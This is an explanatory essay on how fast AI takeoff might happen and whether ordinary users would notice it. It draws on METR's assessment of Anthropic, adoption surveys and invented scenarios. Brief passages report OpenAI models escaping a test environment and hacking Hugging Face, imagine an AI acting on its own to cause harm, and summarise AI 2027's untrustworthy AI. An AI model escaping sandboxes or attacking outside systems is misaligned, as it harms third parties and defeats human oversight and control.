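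Outsiders looking only at public models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz writes that progress in those models could be explained as steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. Even Anthropic's public statements lagged behind. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

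METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right, Anthropic would be improving its models twice as fast as before with AI's help, and about 1.2 times as fast without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

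This guess is the most important number in the assessment and the hardest to check. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and took no payment. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

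Revenue is a less direct sign of progress, and combined figures can mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger share of the total.

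### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
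2. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep going at the new pace, researchers would by now need a speed-up of perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the intermediate steps rest on simple assumptions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a speed-up of about five times would be enough to double progress, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which would mean a 40-fold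 gain if the gain at the time was fourfold.

These differences change how to read every productivity survey. In the simplest version of Cotra's model, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would make algorithms improve twice as fast and models 1.5 times as fast. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's wider survey would make models improve only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. If Anthropic's conversion is right, even a fourfold gain would barely speed up AI progress.

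Cotra is more worried that the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding. One year of data is too little to distinguish compounding acceleration from a one-off burst.

### What experts expected

In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. They also asked some respondents how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half gave it at least about an even chance.

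That result is less striking than it sounds, because the question assumed that AI was already doing nearly all the research, and a speed-up over five years would fit the continuous view as well as the sudden one. The researchers also answered before AI wrote much code at any company. Their forecasts of dates have been unstable too. Only a year earlier, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task had been 2060.

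Specialists have recently underestimated how much AI research would speed up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. *AI 2027*, by contrast, described faster progress than actually occurred in its first year.

The AI companies have the best data, and they expect more automation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, and expects that AI will most likely do most of the development while people still choose directions and judge results. Both companies have an interest in impressing investors, but Anthropic is cautious about its own productivity figures, which makes its account more believable.

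## Would it feel like first using the internet or a mobile phone?

Most people know AI from using it, not from METR assessments or AI companies' internal figures. It is therefore natural for them to compare a much better AI with earlier technologies that they remember using for the first time. People who bought their first mobile phone could call someone from the street that same day, and people who went online for the first time could suddenly read a newspaper from the other side of the world. Meeting superintelligence might be similar, with an ability that nobody had before becoming available within hours.

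Comparing AI with the internet or mobile phones is an informal way to describe what the experience would be like. It isn't a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the best-known people who have made the comparison weren't forecasting that either.

In March 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates put AI in the same class as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. In the essay, which SHRM reprinted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that AI will change how people work, learn, travel and get health care, and that entire industries will reorganise around it. His claim is about how much will eventually change, so someone who expects these changes to take 30 years could agree with it.

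According to People Matters' *The age of AI has begun*, Gates challenged OpenAI in 2022 to build an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement Biology exam, which American students take for university credit. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. Gates called the experience "stunning" and decided he had seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, which let people use computers by clicking on pictures instead of typing commands.

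Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told an audience that "we are at the iPhone moment of AI" (BigDATAwire, 2023). The iPhone wasn't the first smartphone, so the phrase fits a technology that already exists and has just found the product that makes it popular. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the internet, but they expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. Both readings are reasonable, because the internet felt sudden to each new user even though it changed the world slowly.

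### Sudden for the user, slow for the technology

The first message between two networked computers, each the size of a room, travelled 350 miles in October 1969. The public didn't get an internet that carried commercial traffic until April 1995. About half of Americans were online by 2001, and about half of the world's people were online shortly before 2020. An American who first went online in 2001 experienced the results of 32 years of work all at once.

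The other technologies have similar histories. These dates are for the United States, and the years in which use reached half the population are approximate:

| Technology | First system | Landmark launch | Half of Americans | Years from first system to half | Years from launch to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 1969, first message | 1995, open to commercial traffic | 2001 | 32 | 6 |
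| Mobile phone | 1973, first handheld call | 1983, first commercial US network | 2002 | 29 | 19 |
| Smartphone | 1994, IBM Simon | 2007, iPhone | 2013 | 19 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2018, GPT-1 | 2022, ChatGPT | 2025 | 7 | 2.5 |

The choice of first system makes a big difference. The seven years in the last row start with OpenAI's first GPT model. Starting instead with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist in typed conversations, would make it almost 60 years.

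Steady progress can feel sudden to users because people take up a technology only when it is good enough or cheap enough for them. Suppose a mobile phone costs $4,000 in 1983 and the price falls by 15% a year. Somebody who won't pay more than $200 goes without a phone for more than 18 years and then buys one. Other people have different price limits and buy in different years, so the national number of phone owners rises smoothly.

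### ChatGPT as the nearest test

ChatGPT's launch is the closest thing we have to a test of the comparison, because it involved AI and its technical history is well known. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and it gained a million users within two years (Thompson, 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*). In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, which was better at doing what people asked (Weights & Biases, *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*). The model underlying ChatGPT finished its main training in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's public release on 30 November.

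OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Users got a free chat window where they could ask follow-up questions. OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to America in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that rewording a question slightly could change whether it could answer.

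Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many OpenAI employees didn't realise ChatGPT had launched, and others bet on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and, according to Thompson, 100 million within two months.

InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, had been available for ten months without anything like this response. ChatGPT was a fairly small technical step, but it was free and had a better interface, and the public's experience of AI changed greatly as a result. Someone who judged AI only by what they had used themselves might have thought it appeared from nowhere in December 2022, while a programmer who had been using GPT-3 would have seen much more gradual progress.

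Most people weren't part of that first rush, either. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* calculates that weekly ChatGPT use took almost two years to reach 10% of the US population, then about six more months to reach 30%.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have tracked use of all generative AI. Their first survey, in August 2024, found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they compared this with about 20% for the internet two years after its commercial launch and 20% for personal computers after three years. Their later data, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, put the August 2024 figure at 44.6%. Use passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025 and reached 61.8% a year later.

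That is an increase of 17 percentage points in 21 months. A little over 200 million Americans are in this age group, so the increase is about 35 million users, or roughly 55,000 a day. Many of them may have been as surprised as Gates was, even though the national figure rose by less than one percentage point a month.

These comparisons make AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it was. The Decoder notes that personal computers and the internet cost more and needed more technical infrastructure. Verasight, a polling company, estimates that Americans took up AI about four times as fast as they took up mobile phones in the 1990s. But phone companies had to put up masts, and each customer had to buy a handset. ChatGPT spread quickly partly because most people already had the internet and a computer or phone to use it on.

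Generative AI's lead over personal computers was also smaller at work. The Decoder reports that 28% of employees used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Personal computers took three years to reach 25%.

### How people use AI in late 2026

OpenAI now has about a billion users, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults have tried generative AI and 30% use it every day. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in reporting high numbers, but other surveys also find that most adults have used AI.

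Some people use AI without seeking it out. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots, while 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. People who read the summaries but don't use chatbots encountered AI in a search engine they had used for years, and may have had no memorable first encounter with it.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week and 16% daily. In 2023, when Gallup first asked, only 21% used it even occasionally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

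Businesses report less use than workers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau finding that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. Part of the gap probably comes from counting a corner shop and a bank as one firm each. Employees can also use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

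Much of this use is light. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that AI played a part in 6.3% of American work hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but no task has a usage rate above 70%. Gallup found that 65% of employees at firms that have brought in AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

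AI use has also grown much more slowly than AI ability. METR's time horizons have lately grown about tenfold a year, but the share of employees who use AI daily at work rose only from 12% in autumn 2025 to 16% in August 2026.

One reason may be that people have to work out what AI is good for. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and that those who use it at work are more likely to use it elsewhere too. This is consistent with people putting some effort into learning one use for AI and then finding others. A mobile phone's main purpose is obvious from the first call, but somebody can use a chatbot for a year to tidy up emails without finding out that it can also write software.

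### Where the comparison breaks down

People did the research that improved mobile phones and the internet, although computers helped them design chips and the internet helped them share their work. The history of these technologies therefore can't show whether AI will get better at AI research faster than that research gets harder. The share of people using phones or the internet also has to level off, because it can't exceed 100%. AI ability may have a limit too, but nobody knows whether that limit is close to today's level.

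Phones and the internet also needed new equipment for each user. People had to buy a phone with a camera to take photos with it, and fast mobile internet required new masts as well as new handsets. An AI company can put a different model behind the same app. If it has enough computers to serve everyone, hundreds of millions of people could get a new ability on the same day, whereas mobile phones took 19 years from their commercial launch to reach half of Americans. The company might also hold the model back or use it internally first, so the public might not get it until long after it was built.

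The internet and mobile phones stayed recognisable for a long time after people first used them. Someone who learned to make a mobile call in 1995 could still make one in 2005, and links and email addresses still worked in much the same way. People were surprised once and then had years to adjust. In a fast takeoff, they wouldn't have that time. If a company trained a new model every three months, and each was as far ahead of the last as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, then four times a year its customers could open the same app and find something they had never seen before.

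Programmers have already had a mild version of this experience. In late 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which they could handle much harder coding problems. His November 2026 post was titled *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, so programmers may now be having several such moments a year, all through tools they already use.

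These moments can be hard to notice. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and adds, "I wasn't aware of it at the time." AI has written all of Fowler's code since. Getting a first mobile phone is easier to notice. The newsletter AI For Humans suggests that most people would find the start of a takeoff nearly impossible to see, because the period just before a huge change can feel normal. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but it fits Fowler's experience and that of the OpenAI employees who missed the launch of ChatGPT.

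### Why surprise is weak evidence about speed

AI can surprise people under all three views of takeoff. If it jumps to superintelligence in months, people who get access to it will be astonished. If it improves quickly but continuously, users will still get it as a series of releases, some of which will be the first to do something they care about. Even if self-improvement never runs away, another company could surprise people as OpenAI did in 2022, by putting a better interface on an existing model. Being amazed by a new AI product in 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun.

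The comparison is better used to correct two common mistakes. The history of the phone and the internet shows that an ability that seems to appear overnight could have taken decades to develop, so it's a mistake to assume it came from an overnight breakthrough. It's also a mistake to expect a person's first encounter with superintelligence to last as long as its development. Even if AI took ten years to go from human level to superintelligence, someone who hadn't used it in that time could encounter the result in a single afternoon.

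The time between surprises might be more informative than the size of any one surprise. Phones went from calls to text messages to cameras to apps over several decades. If AI users kept meeting equally large changes at shorter and shorter intervals, that would look much more like acceleration. But companies choose when to release their models, often at about the same time as their rivals. In November 2025, the title of "best" model changed hands five times among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026). A user who switched to the new leader each time would have changed models five times in a month, mostly because of competition among three companies rather than five generations of progress in AI.

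## What ordinary users would notice, and when

AI companies usually use and test a new model for weeks or months before customers get it. In a fast takeoff, much of the progress could happen during that wait. What ordinary people noticed would depend on what AI could do and on what companies released, to whom and at what price.

### Between a new ability and its users

Claude Mythos is the clearest example from 2026. Anthropic's research teams were using a preview version in March, when the company polled them about their productivity. In April, Anthropic decided not to release the model generally because people could use it to get past cybersecurity protections across the internet, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In June, the company said it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. Even those customers probably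 got a model that capable months after Anthropic's staff did.

Governments may lengthen the wait. Also in June, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the federal government evaluate their products before a wider release.

If AI research sped up, the public could fall much further behind the newest models even if companies released them as promptly as they do now. With research going ten times as fast, a three-month wait before release would keep from the public what would be two and a half years of progress at the usual pace, instead of three months' worth.

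Companies also have a strong reason to use their best models for research first. One remedy would be to let everybody use a new model before its maker uses it for automated research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned this idea in December but thought that limits on self-improvement mattered more (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

AI companies use the same computers for research and for serving customers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million digital researchers, or one for every 50 of its users. If OpenAI moved a tenth of that capacity to research, it would gain two million digital researchers, and its customers might notice only slightly tighter usage limits. They would notice much more if it moved nearly all of it. But a sudden drop in service would be an ambiguous warning, because a popular release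 can also overload a company's computers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new models, advises companies to prepare for these surges in demand.

Even released models don't reach everyone equally. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, as the minimum that any free ChatGPT user gets. The median OpenAI researcher was using about $600 worth of AI a day by August. A free user and that researcher could have very different ideas of what AI can do, even though both use OpenAI's models.

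A better model also makes no visible difference to a task the old one already did well. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the extreme case of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn and extra intelligence cannot improve on it. Someone who uses AI only to fix the grammar in short emails is in a similar position.

How much improvement people see can also depend on how good an answer they need. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on 615 business questions. With credit for partly correct answers, the models scored 63.9%, 80.7%, 84.9% and 87.2%, from oldest to newest. A user who only wanted a useful start would have seen most of the gain in the first upgrade and very little in the last. But when only complete answers counted, the score rose from 13.2% for the oldest model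 to 47.6% for the newest, so a user who needed the whole answer would have got it more than three times as often.

### If AI jumps within weeks

Three invented cases illustrate how these delays might combine, but they aren't forecasts. All three follow Ruth, who keeps the accounts for a plumbing company with 30 staff and uses a free chatbot at home and a paid one at work. Each case begins when the company behind her chatbot fully automates its AI research.

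Suppose that the company then finds a way to improve its AI without long training runs, and reaches superintelligence in six weeks.

- **Week 1:** Ruth notices nothing. Her chatbot still runs on a model that the company finished months ago.
- **Week 3:** The chatbot gets slower in the afternoons, and the free version runs out of messages sooner. The company raises the price of the work version and blames high demand. It doesn't mention that most of the new demand comes from its own research.
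- **Week 5:** Newspapers report rumours of a breakthrough and emergency meetings with officials. Ruth asks her chatbot about them, but it knows only what it can find in the same newspapers.
- **Week 6:** Superintelligence exists. Ruth is still matching invoices to bank statements, and her phone, her car and the local hospital are the same as before.

What Ruth notices next depends on who, if anyone, controls the AI. If the company releases it, her app could go from helping with the accounts to running the whole business in one update. If the government keeps it secret, the app might not change at all. If the AI acts on its own, she could notice a power cut or something much worse. New medicines and machines could also arrive very quickly once a superintelligence started designing them. Her job might be one of the last things to change, because her employer would have had no time to reorganise.

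*AI 2027* tells a slower version of this story. OpenBrain keeps its early-2027 model for its own research, and the public gets only a smaller, cheaper version in July, when the company announces that it has achieved human-level AI. Businesses nearly stop hiring new programmers. Most people can't use OpenBrain's superhuman AI researcher, and the public hears about it in October only because somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times* with evidence that the AI can't be trusted.

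A mild real example came in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. People learned about this ability from the news, and an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT would not have revealed it.

### If years of progress fit into one

Now suppose the company makes three years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden thought more likely than not. If it releases a model every three months, each one brings as much progress as nine months used to.

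This time Ruth notices the app first. In spring it matches the invoices to the bank statements, and she finds one mistake. In summer it closes the month's books and sends her four questions. By autumn it is phoning customers who haven't paid, and at Christmas the owner asks it whether to buy a competitor.

Older abilities would quickly become very cheap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the price of AI at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years. If prices fell as much in one year, a job that cost $5 in January would cost a cent by December. The newest model could still be expensive and have strict usage limits, because so many people would want it. Ruth's free chatbot would keep improving but stay behind the one that large accounting firms use.

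The news would be full of AI all year. Changes at work would come a little later and might begin when the owner decides not to replace a colleague who retires. The physical world would change least. Ruth might see new data centres, and she might pay more for a phone because AI companies are buying so many memory chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computational biology more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Ruth could therefore read about dozens of promising drugs before her doctor could prescribe any of them.

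### If it takes a decade

In the last case, AI takes ten years to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, because further progress needs many more chips, factories and power stations. The chatbot improves every year, but Ruth rarely sees an update worth telling a friend about. After three years she mostly checks accounts that AI has prepared. After six she spends most of her time with customers who want to deal with a person.

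An ordinary user would notice prices falling until she stopped thinking about usage limits. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected the cost of AI to approach the cost of the electricity it uses, and put the average ChatGPT question at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a thousand such questions would use about five cents' worth of electricity, though harder tasks would use more.

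Physical changes also come well before superintelligence. New power lines and chip factories appear first, and residents argue about where to put them. In year five the plumbing company sends a robot out with each plumber, and by year eight it sends some robots alone. The news covers these disputes, strikes, and at least two presidential elections in which AI is an issue.

The first few weeks could look the same to Ruth in all three cases. Later, the order of events would be a better clue to which case she was in than how impressive her chatbot was. Superintelligence comes before any large change in the physical world in the six-week jump, but after years of such changes in the ten-year rise.

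### Would anyone feel it happen?

Bostrom has long doubted that AI will spend much time at human level. He told Vice that the AI train probably won't stop at "the human-ability station" and is "likely to swoosh right by it". In 2026 he compared the singularity, loosely the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding, to falling into a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him saying that when a traveller crosses the event horizon, beyond which nothing can return, "everything still seems the same as before."

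Altman had used the same image in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, but drew a much more comforting conclusion. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He thought people would get used to each new ability and ask for the next, so somebody amazed that an AI can write a beautiful paragraph would soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. In his view the singularity happens "bit by bit" and will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

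Fortune (2025) placed Altman in the slow, or at least slowish, takeoff camp and reported that some readers accused him of hype. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* was sympathetic to his view because important technologies usually take a long time to get from lab to market. But it suggested he may also have wanted to calm people down, citing a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts.

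Altman's best argument is that an exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If AI doubles in ability every year, each year brings the same proportional change, and people could get used to that. The argument fails if each doubling takes less time than the last. Altman also considers this possibility when he imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. At that speed, people would have very little time to get used to one ability before the next arrived.

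In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Altman had set a very low bar for normal life, because people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes. He expected the world to become strange once superintelligence was built, not when it was merely close. He also disagreed that people had got used to AI. He thought they were mostly too busy to find out what it could do, and said he hadn't fully explored the latest models himself. He added that people can't adapt to some changes, such as competition from something better than them at everything.

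In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts Altman's view with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Altman thinks the change can begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. That makes his claim hard to test, because almost any new AI ability could count as evidence for it.

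Several critics thought the claim was wrong. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, think there is no single ladder that people and machines are climbing, and they blame the attack on OpenAI's poor security. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives who talk about the singularity has defined it.

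Marcus also doubts that there will be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. Altman's view is similar, and Bostrom's image implies that people could miss such a moment even if there is one. They disagree mainly about what comes afterwards and whether people can still turn back. Marcus thinks we could switch AI off today if we wanted to, whereas a traveller past an event horizon cannot get out.

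The people building AI disagree about whether the singularity has begun. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of the "foothills of the singularity". In October, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that its early stages were evident. Altman said in July that we were in the singularity, but in December he said that we were on the eve of it. He had also become less relaxed about it. Sanders reports that Altman wanted governments to limit how far AI could surpass human intelligence, so that people could still understand and predict what was happening.

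### Insiders, outsiders and physical technology

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked whether anybody would perceive an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. Outsiders would see the minds speed up and could record what happened and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually, the activity might look like random noise to them, as perfectly compressed data does.

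The minds inside might notice even less. If their whole world sped up with them, a day would feel as long as before, but the outside world would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power went into more minds instead of faster ones, no individual would get much smarter. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable.

This argument is about whether people could perceive the intelligence itself, but most people would judge AI by its results. A patient can notice that a drug works without understanding how an AI designed it. Hutter also allows for an explosion that outsiders could hardly miss, in which the software society turns more and more of the world's matter into computers and competes with people for resources. His argument suggests that a chat window is a poor place to look for an explosion, since a chatbot has to answer at a speed and level that people can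 follow.

Cotra's preferred measure, physical technology, may be a better place to look. In her picture of a fast takeoff, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. But she writes in Planned Obsolescence that a graph of physical technology better illustrates how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies. That is probably right for the six-week jump, but it fits less well if takeoff lasts several years and people work mostly on a screen. Programmers have already felt large changes, and in the one-year case Ruth's work changes well before she sees any new physical technology.

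Once physical technology did start advancing quickly, the change might feel abrupt even if every step were small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think, argue and vote at their usual speed, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

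For a similar reason, Cotra would like a slower takeoff, with a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

### What people noticed in 2025 and 2026

AI improved enormously in these two years, but *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* found that Reddit users judged new models by their reliability, ease of access, and whether a familiar chatbot had changed, as well as by what the models could do. Its advice to companies includes keeping old models available and not announcing abilities that users can't yet try. Gains were easier to see when a release came with a specific use, as Claude 4 did with the coding tool Claude Code.

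When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users mourned it online, and many felt that newer models lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested GPT-4o and two later models on 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each. Measured empathy hadn't changed, but the models differed in how they balanced caution against trying to help and in how early they detected a crisis. The scoring may have missed whatever users loved about GPT-4o, but the result suggests that people can notice that a model has changed and be wrong about how.

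This evidence partly supports both Altman and Mowshowitz. Most people have carried on living normally through very fast progress, as Altman expected. But if they had got used to AI's new abilities, they would presumably be using them, and most use of AI is still light. Mowshowitz's explanation, that people mostly ignore what AI can do, therefore fits better. The calm so far is little evidence for either man's view of life after superintelligence.

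In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Only 16% of employees use AI at work every day, so most people who think it is moving too fast probably didn't form that view by using it heavily in their jobs. They may be going by the news or worrying about their work. Someone could also answer "too fast" in a year when progress slowed, because the question is about whether the pace is right, not whether it has changed. A better way to find out what people have noticed would be to ask them every few months what AI can now do for them that it couldn't before.
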